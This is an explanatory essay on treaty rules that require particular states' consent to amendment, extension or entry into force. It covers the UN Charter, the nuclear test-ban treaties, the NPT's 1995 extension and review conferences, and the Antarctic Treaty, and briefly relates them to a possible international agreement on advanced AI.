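# Treaty decisions that need particular states' consent: amendment, extension and weighted voting, and what they imply for an AI agreement

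## What does it mean to make a treaty decision depend on particular states?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. The states bound by it, called its parties, sometimes have to decide together when it starts, whether to change or extend it, and when to end it. Many treaties leave such decisions to a majority, and some also require that majority to include certain states. The best-known example is the Charter of the United Nations. Its members cannot amend it unless all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) ratify the amendment, even if the other 188 members all want it.

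A *designated party* is a state whose consent the treaty requires, either because the treaty names it or because it belongs to a class that the treaty defines. The rule requiring that consent is a *consent requirement*. *Veto* is a broader term for one state's power to stop a decision alone, which a state can also have without a consent requirement if it holds enough of the votes. Anyone drafting an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have to decide whether to use rules of this kind, because only a few states have jurisdiction over the companies that build the most capable systems.

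### Four decisions

Treaty lawyers distinguish four decisions, which the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003), a guide for treaty drafters, covers under separate headings. *Entry into force* is the moment a treaty or an amendment becomes binding, once states have met the conditions for it. An *amendment* changes the treaty's text. An *extension* continues a fixed-term treaty beyond its original end date. *Termination* ends the treaty for all its parties and releases them from any duty to keep complying. Most treaties run indefinitely, so they need no extension. The handbook's examples of extension clauses come from agreements on coffee, rubber and food aid.

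The separation matters because a state can have a veto over one of these decisions and no special say in another. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in an annex ratify it. After that, a majority of the parties can adopt an amendment, but only if no party votes against it. A country outside the 44 therefore has no say in whether the treaty enters into force, but could veto any later amendment if it were a party.

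### The general rules

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides default rules for matters that a treaty does not address. It has been in force since 1980, and 119 states had ratified it by May 2026. The handbook treats the convention's rules on amendment and termination as a written form of customary international law, which generally binds even states that have not ratified the convention.

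Under the default rule in Article 24, a treaty enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has consented to it. That would give each of those states a veto, and drafters avoid the rule. According to the United Nations handbook, it has never applied to any of the more than 500 treaties deposited with the Secretary-General.

Amendment works differently. Under Articles 39 and 40, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and every party has the right to take part in the negotiation and the decision. An amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it. Suppose that a treaty limits states A, B and C to 100 units of something each, and A and B agree to lower the limit to 50 while C refuses. The new limit then applies between A and B, but the old one still applies between C and each of them. A state that joins later is bound by the new limit towards A and B and by the old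 one towards C, unless it declares otherwise.

So C keeps the terms it agreed to, and in general it cannot stop A and B from adopting new ones between themselves. (There is a catch. The amending agreement has to fix its own conditions for entry into force. If it does not, the Article 24 fallback returns, and the amendment waits for every state that negotiated it, C included.)

This rule creates two sets of obligations under one treaty, which the handbook counts as a drawback. The drawback is serious when the treaty is meant to hold everybody to the same limit. Drafters can instead choose a rule under which an amendment binds all parties once enough of them have accepted it. The UN Charter has that rule, and the handbook prefers it for amendments to the constitutions of treaty bodies, though it warns that some states may have trouble with it under their domestic law. But if a majority can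 bind a minority, a powerful state has an obvious reason to ask for a veto before it joins.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to be terminated as its own terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no termination clause, any single party can therefore block termination. A treaty also does not normally end because it loses parties, but the Genocide Convention of 1948 ceases to be in force if denunciations leave it with fewer than sixteen.

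The convention has no article on extension. If a treaty has an end date and no clause for moving it, the parties would have to amend the date, and the amendment would bind only those that accepted it.

### Four ways to make some states decisive

The simplest way to make a treaty decision depend on particular states is to list them by name, as with the permanent members of the Security Council and the 44 states of the test-ban treaty. The test-ban treaty's drafters chose the 44 states that had formally taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, and had nuclear research or power reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Because the treaty lists those states by name, building a first reactor in 2010 did not add a country to the list.

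Drafters can instead write a criterion into the treaty that determines which states are designated. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does this with its class of nuclear-weapon States, those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Because of the date, that class is about as closed as a list of names. Other classes change with each decision. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gas emissions, has an annex of national targets, and the parties can amend that annex only with the written consent of "the Party concerned". The designated party for each amendment is therefore the one whose target it would change.

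A treaty can require ratifications from a particular class of states without giving each of them a veto. A 1984 protocol on air pollution in Europe required nineteen ratifications from within the region it covered, so ratifications by Canada and the United States did not count. No single European state could block the protocol under that condition as long as nineteen others ratified.

*Weighted voting* can give a state a veto without naming it in the treaty. States hold different numbers of votes, set by contribution, trade or some other measure, and a decision needs a *supermajority*, a required share above one half. If a decision needs a share T of all the votes, any state with more than 1 − T of them can block it alone. That means more than a third of the votes when the threshold is two thirds, and more than 15 per cent when it is 85 per cent, as it is for some decisions at the International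 Monetary Fund (IMF). Suppose the threshold is 85 per cent and the largest member has 16 of 100 votes. The other members have only 84 votes together, so they cannot pass a decision without it. If the largest member's share fell to 15, it would lose its veto even though the voting rule had not changed.

The same arithmetic can apply to ratification. The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Industrialised countries with more than 45 per cent of those emissions could therefore keep it from entering into force by not ratifying.

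One drafting detail that can decide who has a veto is the measure used to weight states' consent. To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that deplete the ozone layer, needed ratifications from states representing two thirds of "estimated global consumption" of those substances in 1986, but it did not define the phrase. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General announced the protocol's entry into force only after the parties' own information had confirmed that the ratifications were sufficient.

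The effect of a threshold also depends on whether it is a share of all votes or only of votes cast. If it is a share of all votes, a state's absence has the same effect as a vote against. If it is a share of votes cast, absent states are not counted, so a state that wants to block a decision has to attend and vote against it. The handbook advises drafters to make clear which they mean.

Separate majorities in two groups are typical of commodity agreements, where exporters and importers each fear being outvoted by the other. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 could enter definitively into force only if at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of listed exports, and importing countries with 60 per cent of listed imports, consented to it. An exporter with 21 per cent of the exports could block that on its own, even if its economy was much smaller than those of the importers.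 The International Coffee Agreement of 2000 applies the same idea to voting. Its "distributed" two-thirds majority requires two thirds among the exporting members and two thirds among the importing members, counted separately.

According to the handbook, such conditions ensure that the states with the largest interest in a subject, the main contributors, or those without which the treaty could not work are in it from the outset, but they also normally delay entry into force. For example, of six consecutive cocoa agreements from 1972 on, five had not definitively entered into force by 2003. Governments dealt with this through an escape clause that let those that were ready put the agreement into force among themselves. They used it for the 2001 agreement, at a meeting in London in June 2003.

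### Consent at the vote and consent by ratification

A state can express its view of a treaty decision at two points, which may be years apart. First, its delegates vote on the text. Later, the state may have to ratify the decision, formally binding itself, and in many countries the legislature must approve this first. A treaty can require particular states' consent at either point.

The UN Charter requires the consent of particular states when an amendment is ratified. Two thirds of the General Assembly must first vote for the amendment, and a permanent member of the Security Council has one vote there like every other member. The amendment then enters into force only when two thirds of the UN's members have ratified it, including all five permanent members. A permanent member that loses the vote can therefore still block the amendment by not ratifying it. One that votes in favour also blocks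 it if it then fails to ratify, perhaps because its government has changed or its legislature will not agree.

Under the test-ban treaty, any party can defeat an amendment by voting against it. If none does, the amendment enters into force for all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it. A state that voted for the amendment can therefore still block it by not ratifying, but a state that abstained cannot, and is bound if the amendment enters into force.

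When a decision needs ratification, inaction counts as refusal, which gives an obstructive or deadlocked state a good deal of power. A treaty can instead count silence as consent. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, a new annex binds every party except those that give notice within a year that they cannot accept it. Some decisions need no ratification at all, as in the coffee agreement, where the members' council extends the agreement by its own vote.

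### The default outcome

How much power a veto gives a state depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if the parties decide nothing. Suppose ten states have a five-year treaty, and one of them has a veto over extending it. If the treaty lapses by default, that state can end it for all ten by withholding its consent. If the treaty continues by default, a veto over extension has no effect, and the veto that matters is one over ending the treaty. A state with that veto can keep the treaty in force even if the other nine want to end it.

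The coffee agreement shows both effects. It was to expire on 30 September 2007 unless the council extended it, and the council could terminate it at any time before then. Both decisions needed the same distributed two-thirds majority, so importing members with just over a third of the importers' votes could block either an early termination or an extension.

Even where a treaty lapses by default, the state with the veto has only limited power over the others, because the other nine can conclude a new treaty on the same terms without it. They would have to negotiate and ratify again, though, and they may not want a treaty that leaves the tenth state free of any limits.

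In a *withdrawal*, a state unilaterally ends its own obligations under a treaty that continues for the others. Many treaties allow this after a period of notice. If a treaty has no clause on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no such clause, and when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1997, the Secretary-General concluded that it could not leave unless all the parties agreed.

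A state that vetoes a decision blocks it for every party and stays in the treaty. If it withdraws instead, the other parties remain bound to one another, although they may have little reason to continue if the state that left was important.

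## Which decisions in the nuclear treaties need the nuclear powers' consent?

The nuclear powers have a veto over amendments to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the NPT of 1968, but they had no veto over the 1995 decision to make the NPT permanent. That decision needed only a majority of the treaty's parties, so it could have passed even if all five nuclear-weapon States had voted against it.

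### The 1963 test ban and the conference of 1991

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but leaves most underground tests legal. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which negotiated it, had tried to reach a complete ban. According to the United Nations Secretariat's *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995), a background paper for diplomats, they could not agree on whether each of them would allow three or seven international inspections on its territory to check for underground tests.

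The treaty calls these three states the "Original Parties". Under Article II of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (Centre for International Law, 1963), an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all three Original Parties. Once a majority of all the parties, again including all three, have ratified it, the amendment binds every party, even those that voted against it. Each Original Party can therefore block an amendment by withholding its vote or its ratification.

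The three states cannot prevent a conference on an amendment they dislike. Any party may propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties ask for a conference, the depositaries must convene one. The depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's documents and circulate its notices, are the same three states.

By 1991 the treaty had 117 parties, so 39 of them could force a conference. Mexico had launched an initiative in 1985 to turn the partial ban into a complete one, and in December 1990 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, proposed by non-aligned countries, on convening the conference. It met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, with Indonesia presiding and 100 parties attending. The proposal would have added a new article and two protocols to the treaty, permanently banning all nuclear tests.

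Most of the states there supported the amendment because they thought it was the quickest way to end testing. Unlike a new treaty, it would also have bound all 117 parties once 59 of them, including the three original parties, had ratified it under Article II. Those parties included India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT. The ban would not have applied to France or China, which had stayed out of the 1963 treaty and were still testing underground.

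The opponents' main objection was that a simple amendment could not set up a proper verification system for detecting underground explosions. They argued that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the right place to negotiate one.

The conference ended without deciding on the amendment or agreeing on whether to meet again. It voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to ask its president to hold consultations on verification and on sanctions for violations, with a view to resuming the conference at an appropriate time. The United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and most of the abstentions came from Western states. If the same 74 states had voted for the amendment, they would have exceeded the 59 votes needed for a majority, but the amendment would still have failed without British and American consent.

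Better verification would probably not have changed the result. According to a United Nations record, the British delegate told a committee later that year that his country's security depended on nuclear weapons that were "safe, effective and up to date", and that keeping them so would require some further underground tests. Since the early 1980s, the United States had treated a complete ban as a "long-term objective", to follow deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. On 26 November 1991, ten months after the conference, the United Kingdom carried out another test. The next month the General Assembly adopted a further resolution on the subject by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1991). The resolution made no legal difference, because votes in the Assembly could not replace the two missing consents.

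The nuclear powers then changed their own policies. The Soviet Union announced a one-year halt to testing in October 1991, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. In September 1992 the United States Congress imposed a moratorium, which also stopped British tests because Britain used the American test site. On 10 August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament gave one of its committees a mandate to negotiate a complete ban, which led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The majority at the 1991 amendment conference therefore got the negotiation it wanted, but only once the nuclear powers were ready and in the forum they had asked for. The United Nations Secretariat attributed some of this to improved relations between the major military powers. The amendment conference may have helped by keeping attention on a test ban, but it is hard to show that it did.

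### How an amendment to the NPT would have to pass

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear-weapon States promise not to pass nuclear weapons on or help others make them. All parties promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Many non-nuclear states want the nuclear-weapon States to take on stronger duties, and Article VIII determines whether they can add those duties to the treaty.

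The NPT's amendment procedure begins as in the 1963 treaty, in nearly identical wording. Any party may propose an amendment. The depositaries, again the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, circulate it to all parties and must convene a conference if a third of them request one. The NPT has 190 parties, or 191 if North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal some do not accept, is counted, so 64 requests are enough either way.

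At the conference, a majority of all the parties must approve the amendment, which at present means 96 votes. Under Article VIII(2) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that majority must include every nuclear-weapon State that is a party to the treaty. It must also include every other party that was a member of the IAEA's Board of Governors, one of the agency's two policy-making bodies, on the day the depositaries circulated the amendment.

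This second group gives many more states a veto than most descriptions of the NPT suggest. *New Members Elected to the IAEA Board of Governors* (IAEA, 2025) lists the 35 members of the Board for 2025–26. All except India and Pakistan are parties to the NPT, and each of those 33 parties could have blocked any amendment circulated during that year. They were the five nuclear-weapon States and 28 others, including Germany, Japan, Brazil, Luxembourg, Niger and Togo.

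A designated party can defeat an amendment by voting against it, abstaining or staying away, because the approving majority must include that party's vote.

Ratification has the same requirements as the vote. A majority of all the parties must ratify the amendment, including all the nuclear-weapon States and all the parties that were on the Board when the amendment was circulated. Later changes to the Board's membership don't affect whose ratification is required. Togo's term runs to 2027, but if the depositaries had circulated an amendment in January 2026, Togo could still block it in 2035 by failing to ratify. Thirty-three governments would have to complete their domestic procedures, which in the United States include a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

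Even then, the amendment would bind only the states that had ratified it. This matches the Vienna Convention's default rule but differs from the 1963 treaty. If only the minimum of 96 states ratified, the old text would still apply to nearly half the parties. A non-nuclear state that dislikes stricter inspections can therefore avoid them without a veto. The veto matters to a state that wants to stop the others from changing the treaty among themselves, or that expects pressure to accept the change once they have.

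The parties have never amended the NPT. A nuclear power has good reason to want amendments to require its consent, since otherwise 96 non-nuclear states could add a deadline for disarmament to the treaty. The deadline would not bind a nuclear power that refused to ratify it, but it would become the treaty's official standard and leave the nuclear powers outside it. In 2017, 122 states did something similar when they adopted a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-weapon State has joined.

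The states that can veto an amendment have also changed with membership. The requirement covers only nuclear-weapon States "Party to the Treaty", so France and China had no veto for the first 22 years. They gained one when they joined in 1992 and would lose it if they left.

### Why extension had a different rule

The NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970 for an initial 25 years. Article X(2) required a conference at the end of that time to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended "for an additional fixed period or periods". No particular state had to vote in favour, and no state had to ratify the decision afterwards, so it would take effect for every party at once. By joining the treaty, the parties had in effect consented to the result in advance.

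The 25-year term was a concession to states without nuclear weapons. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a permanent treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Italy was among the states that objected. A government that gave up nuclear weapons could not know what threats it would face decades later, or whether the nuclear powers would by then have done anything about their own arsenals. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that did not give notice to leave. The revised draft of January 1968 included the 25-year term and the conference, but it did not let individual states opt out of an extension, so the majority's decision would bind every party.

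The two superpowers had thus given up permanence, but they had not given individual states an easy way out. (A party can still withdraw under Article X(1), on three months' notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to explain those events to the other parties and to the Security Council.)

The nuclear powers probably have no veto under this clause because it would not have protected them from anything. A veto over amendments protects a state from duties it never accepted, but an extension only prolongs existing duties, and the states that drafted the treaty wanted those to last. If Article X(2) had required each nuclear power's consent, one of them could have held up the extension for all the others, and the superpowers had more to lose from that than from being outvoted. The non-nuclear states had asked for a chance to reconsider the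 bargain, and would have gained little from a conference whose decision either superpower could reject.

The clause offered no option of letting the treaty end in 1995, and no rule for what would happen if none of the permitted options won a majority. Choosing a single fixed period also carried a risk, because Article X(2) provides for only one such conference. On a strict reading, the parties could have extended the treaty beyond that period only by amending it, and an amendment would have needed the consent of every nuclear-weapon State and every party on the IAEA Board. A majority that chose a short extension to keep its leverage over the nuclear powers might therefore have given them a veto over any further extension.

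### How the parties made the treaty permanent

The extension conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. The treaty then had 178 parties, so a decision needed 90 votes. By early May there were three proposals.

Canada's draft extended the treaty indefinitely without conditions. It had 103 sponsors when Canada submitted it and 111 by the end, so a majority backed it before anybody voted. Mexico also proposed indefinite extension, but with a list of disarmament measures. A third draft, from eleven states including Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria, proposed successive 25-year periods with a conference at the end of each. The treaty would have continued into the next period unless a majority decided otherwise, and the conferences would have given the non-nuclear states a regular occasion to demand progress.

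The supporters of Canada's draft could have won a vote, but the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, worked to avoid one. The treaty depends on its members' cooperation, and it would not have gained much from a permanent extension that dozens of them had publicly opposed. South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, had suggested combining indefinite extension with principles on disarmament and a stronger review system, and Dhanapala turned this suggestion into a package.

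According to the *NPT Briefing Book* (Simpson and Elbahtimy, 2019), the package that extended the treaty consisted of three decisions, all proposed by the conference president, and a resolution on the Middle East. The first decision strengthened the review process, with conferences every five years and preparatory meetings in the years before each one. The second set out principles and objectives, including a comprehensive test ban by 1996 and negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. It also asked suppliers of nuclear material to require, in new contracts with non-nuclear states, that the buyer accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. The third extended the treaty. The resolution, sponsored by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It mattered most to the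 Arab states because Israel was outside the treaty.

The conference adopted the package on 11 May 1995 without a vote. The third decision's wording made this easier, because it provided that the treaty should continue indefinitely "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty" for doing so. A government that disliked indefinite extension could let the decision pass without endorsing it, since the text recorded only that enough other states were in favour.

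None of these decisions changed the treaty's text, so Article VIII did not apply to them, and the 33 or so states with a veto over amendments had no formal power to stop them. The non-nuclear states obtained disarmament commitments that they could hardly have got by amendment, but these were political undertakings whose legal weight was much less clear than that of the extension. The extension was permanent and took effect immediately. The test-ban treaty followed in 1996, but negotiations on nuclear material for weapons have never properly begun, and there is still no weapons-free zone in the Middle East.

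### Influence without a veto

The nuclear powers got what they wanted in 1995 without a consent requirement, so such a rule might matter less than the power of the states behind it. Some evidence supports this view. The United States spent two years campaigning for indefinite extension in other countries' capitals. At the end of January 1995, less than three months before the conference, it announced that it would prolong its moratorium on testing until a comprehensive ban entered into force, on the assumption that states would sign one by September 1996. It also dropped its demand for a special right to leave that future treaty after ten years. On 11 April the Security Council adopted a resolution that took note of assurances from all five nuclear-weapon States to countries without such weapons. Delegates also argued over whether a vote on extension should be open or secret, but never settled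 the question. Several non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, and one obvious attraction was that it would have shielded smaller governments from pressure.

It is uncertain how much these steps influenced the vote. The United Nations Secretariat noted that some states had told the General Assembly they saw no link between a test ban and the indefinite extension of the NPT. Many non-nuclear states also had their own reasons to want a permanent treaty, the strongest being that it stopped their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons. Some of the 111 sponsors of Canada's proposal would have supported indefinite extension without any campaign.

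The nuclear powers also needed the conference to adopt a proposal, and a veto can only block one. If Article X(2) had required their consent, they could have blocked the proposal for 25-year periods, but they would still have needed 90 votes for their own. They sought those votes through persuasion and concessions. They may have been somewhat more generous because they had no veto to block every alternative.

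The 1995 conference is weak evidence for what happens when a majority and the leading states disagree, because they agreed on the main question. The 1991 conference is a better test, and there the formal right to block amendments was decisive. Most parties wanted a ban on underground testing, but two original parties, the United States and the United Kingdom, did not, and Article II let them refuse it while staying in the treaty. If a simple majority had been enough to amend the treaty, they could still have escaped the ban by withdrawing on three months' notice. But they would have had to leave a popular treaty in public, and leaving would also have freed them from the ban on atmospheric tests, which they did not want to bring down.

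### Review conferences

When people describe the NPT as a treaty that needs everyone's agreement, they are usually thinking of its review conferences, which are separate from amendment and extension. Article VIII(3) provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working, every five years if a majority of the parties want them, but it doesn't specify how they should reach conclusions. The conferences' own rules of procedure ask delegates to exhaust every effort at consensus before voting on a matter of substance. The rules then allow a decision by two-thirds majority, but in practice delegations do not resort to a vote. Any party, nuclear or not, can therefore prevent an agreed outcome by objecting.

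The NPT's review conferences have often failed to reach full agreement. Those of 1980, 1990 and 2005 could not agree on a final declaration. The 1995 conference produced the extension package but could not agree on a review of the treaty's operation, though Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* counts it as a success. Even the 2010 agreement was partial. According to a note in the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the part reviewing the past five years is the president's own responsibility and reflects what happened to the best of his knowledge.

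Three review conferences in a row, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026, ended without agreement on substance. In 2015 the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected the draft's plan for a conference on a weapons-free Middle East. Canada has no nuclear weapons and no special status at a review conference, but its objection counted as much as the other two. In 2022 only Russia objected to the draft, because of passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied.

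A failed review conference does not change any state's obligations. In 2022 the delegates could not agree on a final document, but they adopted a procedural report and scheduled the next conference for 2026. Since 1995 the treaty has continued by default, so no state can end it by withholding agreement at a review conference. If the parties had instead chosen 25-year periods, the first would have run out in 2020, and the decision on the next would have fallen to a conference that could not agree on a final document. Under the eleven states' proposal, the treaty would still have continued, because only a majority vote could have prevented the next extension. If extension had required consensus, Russia's objection would have been enough to let the treaty lapse.

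## How do the consultative parties control changes to the Antarctic Treaty?

Only 29 of the Antarctic Treaty's 58 parties, the *consultative parties*, make decisions. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an amendment, a new rule or another state's entry into their group. The other 29 may attend the meetings but have no vote. If the consultative parties amend the treaty, the others have to accept the change or leave.

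Twelve states signed the treaty in 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961. It reserves the area south of 60° South for peaceful purposes, bans military bases and nuclear explosions there, and allows the consultative parties to inspect one another's stations. Seven of the signatories (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) claim parts of the continent, and the parties without claims do not recognise them. Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty counts for or against an existing claim, and no state may make a new one while the treaty is in force.

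The voting rule exists because of the territorial claims. According to Bastmeijer, Shibata and colleagues in *Regulating Antarctic Tourism* (2023), attempts to introduce majority voting failed because the claimant states would not accept a procedure without a veto. Under majority rule, the other signatories could have regulated land that a claimant regards as its own.

### How a state becomes a consultative party

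Article IX of the *Text of the Antarctic Treaty* (1959) gives the twelve signatories a permanent place at the consultative meetings. A state that joined later may take part only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial research activity there", such as setting up a scientific station or sending a scientific expedition. On this wording, a signatory could stop its research and keep its place, but a later member could not.

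The treaty does not define "substantial" research or specify who decides whether an applicant has done it. In practice the existing consultative parties decide, and one formal objection keeps an applicant out. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts seventeen states that have qualified since 1959. He describes three requirements: substantial research, membership of the treaty's 1991 environmental protocol, and acceptance by every existing consultative party. Guidelines from 2017 list the evidence applicants should submit, but they leave acceptance to political judgment.

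Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021, and neither has received it. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research, and Russia pointed to Canada's lack of dedicated Antarctic infrastructure. The lack of a station should not rule Canada out, because an expedition can also qualify a state under Article IX. But no court or panel reviews objections, so Canada cannot overcome one by showing that it is wrong.

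Some members questioned Belarus's research too, but its larger problem was its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2025) reported that Ukraine, itself a consultative party, and several Western states had blocked the application. The official report of the 2024 meeting cited "current political circumstances" as a reason the parties did not agree on Belarus. Ferrada argues that the two applications became linked, so opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely.

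In May 2026 Türkiye's application also failed, although Japan, the host, had asked the parties to judge each applicant on its merits. This time the objection came from India, according to *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*, an account of the meeting by Bloom, a former American diplomat.

Existing consultative parties have a reason unrelated to science to be cautious about admitting another state, because each one they admit gains a veto over all later amendments and rules. A party that expects an applicant to side with its rivals has even more reason to object.

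### Two ways to amend the treaty

Under Article XII(1), the consultative parties can amend the treaty at any time by unanimous agreement. An amendment enters into force once all of them have ratified it. Each consultative party can therefore stop an amendment by voting against it or, later, by not ratifying it.

The other parties have no part in this decision. The amendment applies to each of them once they ratify it, and they have two years from when it takes effect to do so. Suppose the 29 consultative parties agreed in 2030 to ban tourism, and the last of their ratifications reached the United States, the treaty's depositary, in January 2033. The ban would then bind those 29. If Canada was still not a consultative party and had not ratified by January 2035, it would count as having withdrawn from the treaty.

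The nuclear treaties have different rules for parties that don't accept an amendment. An amendment to the 1963 test ban binds even the parties that voted against it, while under the NPT a party that doesn't ratify an amendment keeps the old text. The Antarctic rule keeps every member on the same text without forcing new terms on anybody, but the treaty can lose members as a result. A state that dropped out would also no longer be bound by the ban on military bases, though that might not matter much if it had no activities in Antarctica.

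A second route to amendment opened in June 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force. Any consultative party can now request a conference of all the parties to review how the treaty is working. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, including a majority of the consultative parties. If all 58 parties attended, 30 votes would be enough, as long as at least 15 came from consultative parties.

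This is easier than unanimity only at the conference itself, because the amendment still enters into force under Article XII(1), which requires all 29 consultative parties to ratify it. A consultative party that loses the vote can block the amendment by refusing to ratify it, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can after losing a vote on amending the UN Charter.

However, the Antarctic Treaty, unlike the Charter, lets parties withdraw if a refusal holds up an amendment. If the amendment has not entered into force within two years of the depositary's sending it to the parties, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. This is the treaty's only clause that lets a state choose to leave. One consultative party can therefore keep the old text in place, but states that want the amendment badly enough can threaten to withdraw, and the refusing state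 has to judge whether the threat is credible.

Every party can use the right to leave, including those that opposed the amendment. A government that only wanted to leave could use it too, but a conference majority would first have to approve an amendment. No consultative party asked for a conference in the thirty years after 1991, so nobody has tested this.

### The Madrid Protocol and 2048

In 1991 the parties adopted comprehensive environmental rules for Antarctica, including a ban on mining, without amending the treaty. They put the rules in a separate agreement, the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), often called the Madrid Protocol. Under Article 4, the Protocol supplements the treaty and does not amend it. It still needed ratification by all 26 states that were consultative parties when they adopted it on 4 October 1991. That took more than six years,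 and the Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998.

The Protocol has no end date, and neither does the ban in Article 7 on any mineral resource activity other than scientific research. Many people believe that the Protocol, or at least the ban, expires in 2048, but if the parties do nothing that year, both continue.

The date comes from Article 25 of the Protocol, which governs amendments. Its first paragraph applies the treaty's unanimous procedure, so the consultative parties could in principle change the mining ban before 2048 if all of them agreed to the change and ratified it. Its second paragraph provides for a review conference, but only if a consultative party requests one once the Protocol has been in force for 50 years, from 14 January 2048.

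To adopt an amendment, the conference needs a majority of the Protocol's parties, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. There were 26 such states, so at least 20 must vote in favour, and six of them could not block an amendment on their own.

The rule for ratification is stricter. The amendment enters into force only after three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 that held that status in 1991. Any of the six that lost the vote could still block the amendment by not ratifying it. The three-quarters condition currently adds nothing, because 26 is more than three quarters of 29. It would matter only if there were at least 35 consultative parties, since 35 would require 27 ratifications.

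The treaty's list of consultative parties grows with each admission, but the Protocol fixes its list of designated parties at 1991. Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic became consultative parties after that year. Each can block an amendment made by the unanimous procedure, but none can block one adopted at a review conference if the 26 earlier consultative parties all ratify it.

Under the fifth paragraph of Article 25, the mining ban can be lifted only if a binding legal regime on mining is also in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. A proposal to change Article 7 at a review conference has to include such a regime, so the conference could not delete the ban without one. The regime would also have to safeguard the interests of both the states that claim territory and those that reject the claims. Governments negotiated a mining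 convention in 1988, but it never entered into force because Australia and France refused to ratify it.

The same paragraph allows any party to withdraw from the Protocol if a conference adopts an amendment to the mining ban and the amendment is not in force three years later. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice. If a conference adopted an amendment in June 2049, for instance, states could give notice from June 2052, and the ban would stop applying to them from June 2054. They would still be parties to the Antarctic Treaty, which has no rule on mining.

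A state that wants to mine cannot create this right to leave the Protocol by itself. At least 20 of the 26 older members must first vote to change the ban, so any seven of them can together prevent both the amendment and the exit. The seven claimant states would be enough. If the vote passes, a single refusal to ratify would keep the ban in place but also allow states that want to mine to leave the Protocol.

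### The liability annex

Most decisions of the consultative parties don't amend the treaty. The parties adopt *measures*, which are binding rules under Article IX and require consent at two stages. First, no consultative party at the meeting may object. Then every government entitled to take part in that meeting must approve the measure, often after passing a law at home, before it binds anyone.

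The annex on liability for environmental emergencies shows how long this can take. The Protocol committed its parties to write rules on liability, and the consultative parties adopted them in Stockholm in 2005 as Annex VI. The annex covers scientific expeditions as well as tourist cruises, and requires their organisers to take steps to prevent accidents, prepare for emergencies and respond quickly if, say, a ship spills oil. An organiser that doesn't respond must pay for the clean-up, even if the accident wasn't its fault, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship.

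All 28 states that were consultative parties in 2005 have to approve the annex. Only 19 had done so by May 2024, according to *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the Annex on Liability*. The paper attributes the delay mainly to disagreements during the negotiation and many parties' dissatisfaction with the result. The number was still 19 in March 2026. On 24 November 2026 the Japanese cabinet decided to accept the annex, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *南極の事故費用、活動の主宰者に負担義務* (2026). The remaining eight are the United States, China, India, South Korea, Brazil, Argentina, Belgium and Bulgaria.

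No state formally objected to the annex in 2005. It remains out of force because some governments have not approved it. They have little reason to hurry, since under the approval rule no approval has legal effect until all the others have been given. Japan's former environment minister, asked why his country had taken twenty years, said the government had considered how many others had approved and whether the annex was likely to enter into force. If several governments reason this way, they are waiting for one another.

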